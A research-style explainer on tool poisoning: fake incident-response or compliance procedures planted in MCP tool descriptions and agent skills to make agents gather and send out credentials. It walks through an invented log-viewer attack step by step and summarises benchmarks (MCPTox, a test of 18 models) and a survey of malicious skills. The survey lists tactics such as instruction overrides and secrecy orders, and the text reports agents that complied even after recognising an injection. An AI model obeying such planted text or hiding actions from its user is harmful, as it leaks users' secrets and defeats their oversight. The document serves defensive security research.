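# How Fake Incident-Response Instructions in Tool Manifests Make AI Agents Leak Secrets

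## How agents read tool manifests, and why a false incident-response procedure can work

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, run commands, query a database or send requests over a network for its user. To use a tool, the agent needs a description of what the tool does and how to call it. The tool manifest provides this description, and its author is often a stranger to the user.

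An attacker who can write or alter a manifest can add instructions to it, and could disguise them as incident response, an organisation's procedure for investigating, containing and recovering from a security breach. The attacker claims in the manifest that a breach is in progress and adds a false procedure that requires the agent to gather secrets (passwords, keys, tokens and other credentials that grant access) and pass them on. Social engineers call this kind of invented identity or situation a pretext. The procedure ends in exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. Whether the pretext can work depends on how manifests reach the model and how closely a false procedure can resemble a real one.

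### How a manifest reaches the model

Most agents run in a loop. In the standard set-up that *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) uses, the agent receives a user's prompt and then alternates between reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs until it requests no more tools. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the framework, carries out each tool call and adds the result to the context window, which is all the text the model receives at that step.

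Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that appeared in November 2024. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that connecting M applications to N tools used to take up to M × N custom integrations, so ten applications and twenty tools might have needed 200. With MCP, each application and each tool implements the standard once.

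*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes how an agent receives and uses tool information. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the user's application opens a client to talk to it. The client sends a tools/list request, and the server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and input schema, which defines the tool's parameters and can describe them in words. The framework copies the descriptions verbatim into the context window. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a tools/call request with the arguments, and the response is also added to the context. The tool description therefore affects the model's planning, the parameter descriptions affect how it fills in the arguments, and the response affects what it does next.

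The description field has no length limit and no restriction on content. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional properties describing its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse any tool call and that applications show users the inputs before sending them. The list of tools may also change after the user has connected, so the agent may later receive a different description from the one someone read and approved.

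Skills are the other common kind of manifest. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how the folder loads in stages. At startup, the agent puts only the name and description of each installed skill in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any user request. If a request seems to match a skill, the agent reads the full instruction file, SKILL.md. That file can point to others, which the agent opens only when it needs them. In Anthropic's example, a PDF skill keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file that the agent reads only when it has a form to fill in. The agent can also run a bundled script without loading its code into the context.

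The staging saves space, but a reviewer who reads only the short description sees very little of what the agent may eventually read. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can direct the model to exfiltrate data, and advises users to audit every file in a skill from a less trusted source.

### One context, several authors

By the time an agent starts work, its context may hold the operator's instructions, the user's request, manifests from several outside parties, and the contents of files or web pages. Chat formats mark which part came from whom, but a model learns to give those marks weight only in training, and nothing in its architecture forces it to. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything is joined in one sequence of tokens and that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison, a software developer, coined the term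 "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also relies on mixing trusted and untrusted text.

In indirect prompt injection, the form that matters for agents, someone other than the user or operator places instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a document. Shaikh and Montaruli credit Greshake and colleagues with formalising it. Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection in a tool manifest. The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated it publicly in April 2025.

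Malicious instructions are easier to hide in a manifest than in a web page because manifests are supposed to contain instructions. An operator can tell an agent to treat every web page as data, but the same rule for manifests would break most tools, because the agent has to follow a tool's description to use it correctly. The agent also reads the poisoned description before it begins any task. Researchers have built versions of the attack in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool, but the tool's description changes how the agent uses other, legitimate tools.

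Skills are even more exposed. Li and colleagues argue that MCP keeps a partial boundary between data and instructions because the model calls defined operations with defined parameters. A skill file consists entirely of instructions. Once a user approves the skill, its text has roughly the same authority as the operator's own directions, and that single approval persists. In a post on poisoned tools, Microsoft similarly warns that an agent using MCP cannot tell its owner's legitimate instruction from a malicious one that an upstream maintainer has inserted.

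### What real incident responders do

The standard American reference for incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced a 2012 guide in April 2025 and distinguishes events from incidents. An event is anything observable, such as a login attempt. An incident actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or violates or threatens to violate security policy. Incident handlers review a report, verify that an incident has occurred, and estimate its severity and how urgently they must respond. The organisation declares an incident when the facts meet criteria it has already defined.

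Responders then collect evidence by recording their own actions and gathering data about the attack. They preserve the integrity of both, along with their provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from. They restrict access to these records because they can describe weaknesses an attacker has exploited. Containment stops the incident from spreading, for example by moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. During recovery, staff restore systems from clean backups, install patches and change passwords.

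The third revision leaves out step-by-step instructions, on the grounds that the details now change too quickly for a static document, and refers readers to playbooks from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) instructs responders to capture images of disks and memory, log every item of evidence, and keep incident data in storage that only they can reach. Containment includes rotating private keys and service account secrets wherever compromise is suspected, which means issuing new credentials and invalidating the old ones.

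### What a pretext can borrow

The most obvious feature that a fake incident-response procedure borrows from a real one is urgency. Real incidents do call for speed, and CISA expects federal agencies to notify it within an hour. There is some evidence that urgency also influences agents. TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* covers a test by the security company Varonis, which connected an agent to an email inbox and filled the account with invented company data and credentials. When an attacker posed as a team lead and asked for access to an internal test environment, the agent granted it, even in a strict configuration that warned of email scams. Varonis explained that the verification step failed once the request appeared operationally urgent. The same agent recognised a phishing page and rejected a malicious app, but it failed to check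 who was asking for access. The test used email, though, and agents might respond differently to the same request in a manifest.

Incident response also gives some people exceptional authority. An organisation's response policy names in advance the roles that may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, and these don't normally include the author of a tool such as a log viewer. A false procedure can still invoke this kind of authority to justify setting aside the user's task and the agent's usual limits.

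A forger can also exploit the confidentiality of real incident response. CISA advises responders to avoid "tipping off" an attacker, who may be watching, and to notify users of compromised machines by phone rather than email. This gives the forger a plausible reason for telling the agent to keep quiet. But real responders keep information from the intruder and outsiders. Nelson and colleagues want the owners of affected systems kept up to date, so a procedure that tells the agent to hide it from its own user contradicts that guidance.

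Unlike most pretexts, incident response offers a plausible reason to handle credentials. Responders do rotate keys, and a memory image may well contain passwords. They also work with outside contractors, so even an unfamiliar recipient can seem plausible. But sending a key's current value to somebody else does not help rotate it. A responder needs to know which key it is and who owns it, and then replaces it.

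### An invented example: the log viewer

Suppose a developer asks an agent why last night's automated job failed. The agent can read files on the developer's computer and is connected to a third-party MCP server that offers a log-viewing tool. The company, tool and attack are invented.

At discovery, the client requests the list of tools and the framework copies the log viewer's description into the context. Most of the description is ordinary documentation. The rest is a claim that an incident is under way, with a procedure that supposedly comes before all other work. No tool has run yet, and the developer may have seen only the tool's name. An incident responder would treat the claim as an unverified report from an outside party. NIST advises taking such reports seriously and checking them, which here means calling the company's own security team on a number the company already has. The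 responder might also notice that a tool description is a strange place to tell one customer about a breach, since it goes to everyone who installs the tool.

During collection, the agent uses its file-reading tool to open files that contain secrets, supposedly to find out what the intruder could have taken. The log viewer has no access to those files, but the agent can open them because it already works with the developer's permissions. An honest responder would list the credentials at risk by name and owner and check the records of their use, but would rarely need their values. If the case required a full disk image, an authorised person would take it under the company's evidence rules.

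The next step is staging, which means gathering stolen data in one place before sending it out. The agent copies the secrets into a single summary with a label that suggests it is evidence. A real evidence file would have a log of who collected each item, when and from which machine, and it would stay in restricted storage inside the organisation. A careful responder would also avoid putting live credentials in one document, because that document could itself be stolen.

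Exfiltration can look like the job the developer asked for. The agent calls the log viewer and passes the bundle in a parameter described as being for case details. The server returns genuine log lines, and the developer gets a correct answer about the failed job. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) points out that credentials in a tool call leak through two channels, because they reach the outside service and also remain in the local log of tool calls.

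An honest responder would revoke the exposed credentials, issue new ones and tell the owners, and would send nothing to an address that came with the alarm. A forger has to leave out the revocation step, because quickly replacing the credentials would make the stolen copies useless. A supposed incident procedure that collects secrets but leaves them all valid is suspicious for that reason alone.

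### Willison's three conditions

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The log viewer's server supplies the last two, because its manifest is untrusted content and a call to the server sends data out. The developer's files are the private data. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging this mixing of tools from different sources, where each may look harmless when someone reviews it alone.

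The first condition can easily arise by accident. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case with no attacker, in which a coding assistant needed one access token from a configuration file that also held production passwords. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, sending the contents to an external AI service each time. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved every environment variable on the computer, exposing more credentials. It would take little to get an agent that behaves this way to open a file of secrets.

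The logs in the example are also untrusted content, because outsiders can write to them by sending traffic to the system. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studies an attacker with no credentials who sends traffic to a public service, knowing that a language model will later read the resulting log entries. The model in that study cannot call tools, and the harm is that it writes a misleading summary or labels a malicious event benign. An attack on an agent with file access and a network connection could do more harm. Replacing the poisoned log viewer with a legitimate one would still leave the second condition in place.

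Willison does not expect filters to solve the problem. Vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, but Willison calls that a failing grade in web security and advises users who combine their own tools to avoid having all three conditions at once.

### How directly the evidence bears on incident-response lures

Five brief searches of the web, research preprints and news in December 2026 found no documented tool manifest that posed specifically as an incident-response runbook, but such a limited search can't show that none exists. Shaikh and Montaruli's taxonomy of 25 classes of MCP attacks includes "authority spoofing" but no class for false incident response. The playbooks in *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) are security write-ups with false claims about how to exploit a weakness, not incident-response procedures.

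The documented cases tend to involve either a tool manifest or a false incident-response procedure, but not both. Among those in manifests, *SkillSecurer* (2026) includes machine-generated test skills with false duties. In one, a skill for tracking home fermentation, a supposedly routine backup step sends out the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. In another, a "compliance" rule requires the agent to change failed test results to passes, supposedly to avoid needless incident escalation. In a Microsoft scenario, someone silently updates the description of an approved invoice-checking tool, and a finance agent attaches a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to its next call because the new text presents this as a fraud check. The scenario is an illustration, not a report of a particular breach, although Microsoft says it reflects techniques observed in 2026.

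The incident-response story also appears outside tool manifests. In a self-play exercise in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a model had to invent chat messages that might extract a secret, and in its first attempt it posed as a security auditor citing an incident-response protocol. The same model played the target, so the exercise gives little evidence of whether the message would work on others. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) contains a résumé with a false "security protocol" that directs an agent to email the user's password to what looks like an audit address.

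The security company Straiker has come closest to a full demonstration. It planted a false fix in the monitoring data of an agent that looks after running systems. The agent found a failed login beside the planted record, treated the fix as the remedy, and deployed the attacker's software in production as if this were routine incident response. But the text was in monitoring data rather than a tool manifest, the agent already had instructions to apply such fixes, and Straiker did not show any theft of secrets.

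The lure is worth taking seriously because manifests can carry false duties, and agents have acted on false urgency and false repairs from other sources. Attack success rates (the share of valid test runs in which an attack met the study's own definition of success) for false compliance duties, or for the persuasion tactics that researchers have tried on models, do not directly predict how often an incident-response lure would work. It could do better because it gives the agent a reason to touch credentials, or worse if the model has learned to refuse sudden demands for secrets.

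## Poisoned tool descriptions: the first demonstration and a test of 18 models

The log-viewer attack closely resembles an April 2025 experiment described in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer wrote an MCP server with a tool for adding two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent. The tool had a third parameter, a free-text note that addition doesn't need. In the tool's description, they instructed the agent to read two files before each calculation and put their contents in the note. One file was Cursor's own list of MCP servers, which often includes credentials for them, and the other was an SSH private key.

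The instructions gave a technical pretext, that the tool wouldn't work without the note. They also told the agent to talk about the mathematics of addition and not to mention the files, since that might upset the user. Cursor's agent read both files and sent them to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed only a simplified summary, and even the expanded view left out the key.

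In a second experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected a trusted email server alongside the malicious one and added a false rule about the email tool to the calculator's description. According to this rule, every message had to go to one fixed address because of a proxy problem, and breaking the rule would crash the application and destroy data. When the user asked for an email to a particular person, the agent sent it to the attacker's address instead and showed the change only in the tool call's arguments. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. An attacker could combine it with a "rug pull", showing the user a harmless description and changing it after approval. The malicious server might then never appear in the user's log of the agent's tool calls.

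Invariant Labs reported no number of trials, so the experiments show that the attack can work but not how often. Neither pretext involved a security breach, and the demand for secrecy is closer to the incident-response lure than either of them.

### MCPTox, the first large benchmark

In August 2025, Wang, Gao and colleagues tested the attack on a much larger scale in *MCPTox*. They took 353 genuine tools from 45 working MCP servers and, with help from language models, wrote 1,348 test cases. Each case pairs an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool, whose description goes into the agent's system prompt beside those of the genuine tools. The attack succeeds if the agent uses a genuine tool to do what the attacker wants, for example by reading a private key with the server's own file reader.

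The attacker sometimes makes the tool imitate a common function, such as telling the time, and sometimes disguises it as a background security check with a rule for every file operation. The most effective attacks, with an average success rate of 46.7%, altered one argument, such as the recipient of an email, without changing which tool the agent chose. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is harder to detect because the call still fits the user's request.

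Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. Rates ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models very rarely refused explicitly, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text. More capable models were often more vulnerable, and turning on reasoning raised the success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following, which also makes models more likely to follow poisoned descriptions.

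According to Wang and colleagues, an effective poisoned description needs a trigger that sets when the agent acts, a malicious action and a plausible justification. They took attack instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts them in tool outputs, and moved them into tool descriptions. These attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, compared with 41.8% for the MCPTox cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing trigger. But the older instructions also lacked a justification, so the comparison doesn't show how much a good one contributes. Their own examples rely heavily on security as the justification, presenting the theft of a key as a permission check and the diversion of email as secure routing.

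The benchmark isolates the effect of emphasis better, because Wang and colleagues reran their cases with either a tag marking the instruction as important or a command to disregard everything earlier. These additions raised the average success rate by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively. With the importance tag, attacks that altered an argument succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet 6.4% of the time, down from 47.7% without it. The command to disregard earlier instructions raised that rate from 47.7% to 53.7%. Emphatic wording may help a model recognize an attack in some cases and make it more likely to comply in others.

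MCPTox counts the tool calls that a model proposes. The researchers did not check whether a tool then ran or whether anyone received a stolen file.

### Microsoft's finance agent

In June 2026, Microsoft's Incident Response team published the scenario of the finance agent and the thirty unpaid invoices. It is an illustration, not a reported breach. Microsoft names no victim and gives no count of real attacks.

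The agent helps analysts with supplier invoices. It connects to a database of approved suppliers, an Outlook mailbox, and an outside MCP server that checks bank details against a reference database. The manager responsible for the service has reviewed and approved the outside server, but nobody has done a separate security review.

In the first phase, the poisoning, a developer updates the outside server without changing the tool's name or its summary for users. The developer hides the request for the invoices and its fraud-check pretext among apparent formatting guidance in the longer description that the agent reads.

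In the second phase, which Microsoft calls "silent re-trust", the new text goes live unless the company has configured its system to require fresh approval. In the third phase, an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the invoices using the analyst's permissions and sends a summary of them in an extra parameter alongside the bank details.

In the last phase, exfiltration, the server returns a plausible confirmation and quietly copies the summary to an address the attacker controls. The analyst gets an answer that looks normal, and under default settings there may be no alert.

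The stolen data in this scenario are business records, not secrets, but the pretext is much closer to incident response than Invariant Labs' broken calculator was. Checking for fraud is a real security duty that could plausibly require invoices. The company has also already approved the recipient, so a rule that blocks only unfamiliar destinations would let the call through. Microsoft therefore recommends inspecting the data in outgoing calls, among other controls.

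### Twelve frameworks, 18 models and a planted secret

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, went further than MCPTox by running the tools and checking what arrived at the other end. They also wanted to know whether the framework between the protocol and the model offers any protection.

In each run, the researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers. The legitimate server had five tools, for reading, writing and listing files and for sending and fetching data over the web. The malicious server supplied the poisoned material. A shared folder contained a file with a unique fake secret, and a separate server logged every request it received. The researchers gave the agent a harmless task and recorded its tool calls. The attacker controlled the malicious server but had no access to the user's messages, the system prompt or the framework's code.

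The test covered 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 frameworks, counting OpenAI's plain API as a framework. The 9,720 planned runs took place from 22 to 24 July 2026, except for 268 that were skipped, mostly because four frameworks did not support GPT-5.5. Errors spoiled another 237. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 valid runs, or 22.9%. A second pass through the whole set gave an overall success rate within 0.1 percentage points of the first.

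Shaikh and Montaruli count outcomes of very different severity as successes and sort them into three tiers of evidence. The last column of this table divides their counts by the number of valid runs.

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes | Share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a tool call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| The receiving server logged a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
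| The receiving server logged the secret itself | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The researchers therefore verified the theft of a secret in about one valid run in 36. The headline figure of 22.9% is far higher, but it is not the rate at which agents leaked secrets. For example, in 290 of the 1,371 runs in the weakest tier, the agent read the planted file but sent nothing.

But 2.8% probably underestimates how often a real attacker would obtain the secret. In 1,067 runs of the weakest tier, the agent put the receiving server's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. Those tools were stubs that recorded the call, returned a dummy answer and sent nothing on, but a real attacker running the malicious server would receive everything in the call. This is how the attacker gets the key in Invariant Labs' first experiment and the invoices in Microsoft's scenario. Shaikh and Montaruli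 do not report how many of the 1,067 calls contained the secret. If all of them did, the share of valid runs with a stolen secret would rise to about 14%.

### Differences between models

The choice of model mattered far more than anything else in the study.

| Model | Successes / valid runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
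| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 / 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 / 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 / 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 129 / 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 133 / 473 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 159 / 533 | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 183 / 533 | 34.3% |
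| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 / 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 / 529 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 / 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

Refusals had become much more common since MCPTox, at least in the best models. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times because of the poisoned description. Stronger models were also no longer consistently easier to fool. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than both its predecessor and the much smaller Ministral. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that each company's investment in safety training probably matters more than a model's size or age. They also note that all 45 scenarios build on published techniques, so some models' training data may have included similar attacks.

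DeepSeek-R1's low figure calls for some caution. Wang and colleagues had measured a success rate of 70.9% against a model of the same name, about twenty times as high. The two studies used different attacks and different definitions of success, which could account for much of the gap. The model may also have rarely got as far as using its tools in the later study. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completes the same tasks without an attack, so an agent that works badly could look secure.

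In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. Four runs are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that anyone who monitors agents by reading their explanations can't assume an agent resisted an attack because it recognised one. The most vulnerable models, including Nova Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, complied without any sign of noticing the attack.

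### Accidental protection in two frameworks

None of the twelve frameworks checked tool descriptions for malicious instructions. In nine of them, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. Two others did better, for reasons unrelated to detecting attacks.

The attack succeeded in 16.6% of runs on Pydantic AI, which rejects any tool whose name duplicates an existing one. The attacker reuses a legitimate tool's name in 14 of the 45 scenarios, and this rule stopped 250 runs before the model received anything. Excluding those runs, the attack succeeded in 123 of 492 (25.0%), about the same rate as in the other frameworks. An attacker who used a new name would get past the rule.

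AG2's rate was only 4.6%, and the receiving server never logged a request from it. AG2's tool executor seldom completed the outgoing call the attack needed, although the models still generated it. Shaikh and Montaruli advise against treating AG2 as secure, since a different set-up would send those calls. At the other extreme, smolagents had a rate of 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as commented code, and the researchers suspect that safety training on ordinary tool definitions carries over poorly to this format.

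Although the averages were similar, individual models' rates differed between frameworks. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar frameworks, so a company can't assume that a model's overall score will hold in its own set-up. The framework vendors that Shaikh and Montaruli contacted declined to take responsibility, and the researchers' own description scanner caught fewer than half of the scenarios.

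### The compliance pretext

Some tool descriptions in the study, written in Chinese or German, presented exfiltration as a mandatory compliance step. These were the study's closest match to a false incident-response procedure, and they succeeded in 66.0% of valid runs, nearly three times the overall rate. An attack that relied on markers of authority in the protocol's own style succeeded in only 7 of 210 runs (3.3%).

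The comparison can't show whether agents are more likely to follow a bureaucratic reason than a bare claim of authority, because the two attacks differed in other ways. The compliance text was in another language, and the researchers think this made the difference, because safety training may be weaker outside English. The compliance text also had authority markers of its own and a different format. Any of these differences, alone or together, could have raised the success rate.

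The 3.3% figure also seems to come from a single wording of the attack, because the authority-marker attack had 210 runs, and one scenario tested across 12 frameworks and 18 models would give at most 216. Other results in the study show that the exact pretext can matter a lot. In four scenarios, the attacker made false claims about the technical channel, for example that an instruction had arrived as a notification or that a tool had just registered itself. Success rates for these similar pretexts ranged from 3.8% to 22.5%.

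Shaikh and Montaruli describe a second compliance pretext among their most effective designs. The attacker names a legitimate tool and presents the transfer of a file of secrets as compliance logging. They give no separate success rate for this attack or for the simplest one, a direct order with no reason attached. The 29.2% they quote beside that order is the average for its whole class of scenarios, excluding AG2. The study therefore has no matched baseline for measuring how much a compliance reason adds.

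A proper test would change only the stated reason (none, compliance or an incident) and keep the language, requested action, destination and position of the text the same. Repeating the test in a second language would show the effect of language separately. Until somebody does this, the 66.0% is good evidence that an attack with a compliance pretext can be very effective, but weak evidence that the pretext makes it effective.

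The study adds a little support for the MCPTox finding about altered arguments. Its most successful class of attack, at 51.9%, was "parameter binding", which works through a tool's arguments. This is relevant to the log viewer, where the theft also happens in a parameter of a call the user wants the agent to make.

### Injection results for newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since July 2026. Most newer results come from tests of indirect prompt injection in general rather than tool descriptions specifically.

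In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public, self-funded tracker of safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best against injection attacks, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind. The attackers' success rate was 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither outlet gives separate figures for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

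The nearest exact numbers for Claude come from the Opus 5 system card, the testing report Anthropic published at the model's release. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives them as 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, again within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the later models' system card, reports that Fable 5.1 is more robust to indirect injection than Fable 5.

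OpenAI's closest figure is for GPT-6 Sol. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. The gap matters for agents because a poisoned manifest is an indirect attack.

These percentages are not directly comparable because Gray Swan's figures allow the attacker 15 attempts, while Shaikh and Montaruli count single runs. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 14% of the time. The choice of attacks also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average in OpenAI's tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed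 AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for the same model in the Gray Swan test that Anthropic used. The 15-attempt measure better reflects the position of someone who controls a popular tool, since every user and every update gives that person another try.

Software around the model can lower the rate further. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards. None succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic added a scanner for incoming text and a separate check that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder notes that an attacker would have to get past both. A company that connects the same model to its own tools without those safeguards should not expect the same result.

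Determined attackers have also succeeded where fixed tests suggest little risk. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. They succeeded against all 13 models. The contest predates the current models, but concealment also matters for the incident-response lure, because a user who sees the agent collecting keys can stop it.

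The security company PromptArmor builds its tests from attacks it has found in real products. In November 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on the leading models of every provider it tested, and described itself as the only known benchmark to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's benchmark has since succeeded against that model too, with a 2.5% success rate. PromptArmor's tasks are long pieces of office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, so they are closer to the job of Microsoft's finance agent than short coding exercises would be.

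## Coercive language in malicious agent skills

Researchers wrote all the poisoned tool descriptions tested so far. Skills provide evidence from real attackers, because almost anyone can publish one and public registries index tens of thousands of them. Surveys of these registries show what attackers write to influence an agent, but rarely how often agents obey. None of the real skills the surveys describe in detail posed as an incident-response procedure. Some posed as safeguards or routine company procedures, and a few of those resemble incident-response procedures.

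### Finding malicious skills in public registries

The first large survey was *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In January 2026, three months after Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent Claude Code, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from two community registries. They searched the scripts and written instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as instructions to disregard the user or code that reads credentials. They used fixed rules to search the code, and both fixed rules and a language model to search the free text. The search produced 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the total.

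Many legitimate programs read an API key or send data to a server, so a suspicious pattern doesn't prove bad intent. The researchers therefore ran every candidate skill in an isolated container with fake API and SSH keys as decoys. They ran each skill several times with different inputs, for up to 60 seconds, and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. A skill went to human review if it sent a decoy credential to an outside server, contacted an undocumented address, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly tried to gain extra privileges.

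That happened with 762 skills. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each one, comparing its behaviour with its documentation. They counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. This left 157, about one in 630 of all the skills collected. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with a reason to behave suspiciously, such as password managers and penetration-testing programs. The registries later removed all 157.

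The true number of malicious skills is probably higher. A 60-second run can't catch a skill that waits for a particular date or acts only on a company's production machines, and the researchers did not run most of the 94,093 skills in which they found no suspicious pattern. They also reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates by hand. They found dormant triggers that the test had not activated in 93.2% of these, and another 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. If the 93.2% rate holds for all 4,130 candidates, about 3,850 are dormant malicious skills, nearly 25 times the confirmed number. This estimate is uncertain because nobody saw those skills do any harm.

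### Malicious text and malicious commands

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 problems in the 157 skills, about four per skill. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md, the written instruction file, and 8.5% were in scripts, so a scanner that examined only the scripts would have missed most of them.

But the 84.2% includes every problem found in an instruction file, and many of these were not attempts at persuasion. For example, it includes commands that download an attacker's program when the agent runs them. Only 209 of the 632 problems (33.1%) fell into categories that the researchers class as instruction-level attacks, such as overriding the agent's instructions or manipulating its behaviour. At least 323 of the 532 problems in instruction files were therefore of other kinds, such as running remote scripts or collecting credentials.

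One publisher accounts for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%) and 370 of the 632 problems. Its skills impersonated 85 brands in 15 industries and shared 26 identical lines of text. The publisher assured users that their credentials were never transmitted, but the skills installed a script from a remote server. This social engineering seems to be aimed more at the person choosing the skill than at the agent.

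### Data thieves and agent hijackers

Liu and colleagues distinguish attackers they call data thieves, who steal information through code, from agent hijackers, who redirect the agent through text. They attributed 110 skills to data thieves because these skills ran a remote script but didn't try to override the agent's instructions. They attributed another 16 to agent hijackers because these tried to override the instructions but didn't run a remote script. Only eight skills did both, compared with about 18 expected if the two techniques were unrelated. The researchers take this negative association as evidence of two separate strategies.

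The dominant publisher may account for much of the association. At least 83 of its 85 skills ran remote scripts. If none of them tried to override the agent's instructions, about 11 of the other 72 skills would use both techniques by chance alone, not far from the eight the researchers found.

The odds of sending data out were about one-seventh as high for hijackers' skills as for data thieves' skills. Hijackers mostly wanted control of the agent. This limits what we can learn from the survey about fake incident-response procedures, which must both pressure the agent and steal secrets. A data thief's script can collect secrets by itself once someone runs it, so the attacker has much less persuading to do.

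The division isn't complete, however. The researchers also labelled "behaviour manipulation", a broader category that includes coercive wording meant to push an agent into unsafe actions. Of the 157 skills, 41 combined it with both collecting credentials and sending data to an outside server. The researchers don't report whether the wording made the agent take part in the theft or only discouraged it from warning the user while a script stole the data.

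### Six ways of putting pressure on an agent

Liu and colleagues also counted the techniques that attackers used to take control of the agent.

| Technique | Instances | What the attacker tells the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 60 | The skill takes priority over other instructions |
| Safety bypass | 35 | Safety rules or checks do not apply |
| Coercive language | 33 | Compliance is compulsory, and refusal is a serious violation |
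| Secrecy orders | 20 | The user must not hear about an action |
| Autonomy override | 12 | The agent must not ask the user for a decision |
| Silent operation | 4 | The agent should act without any visible sign |

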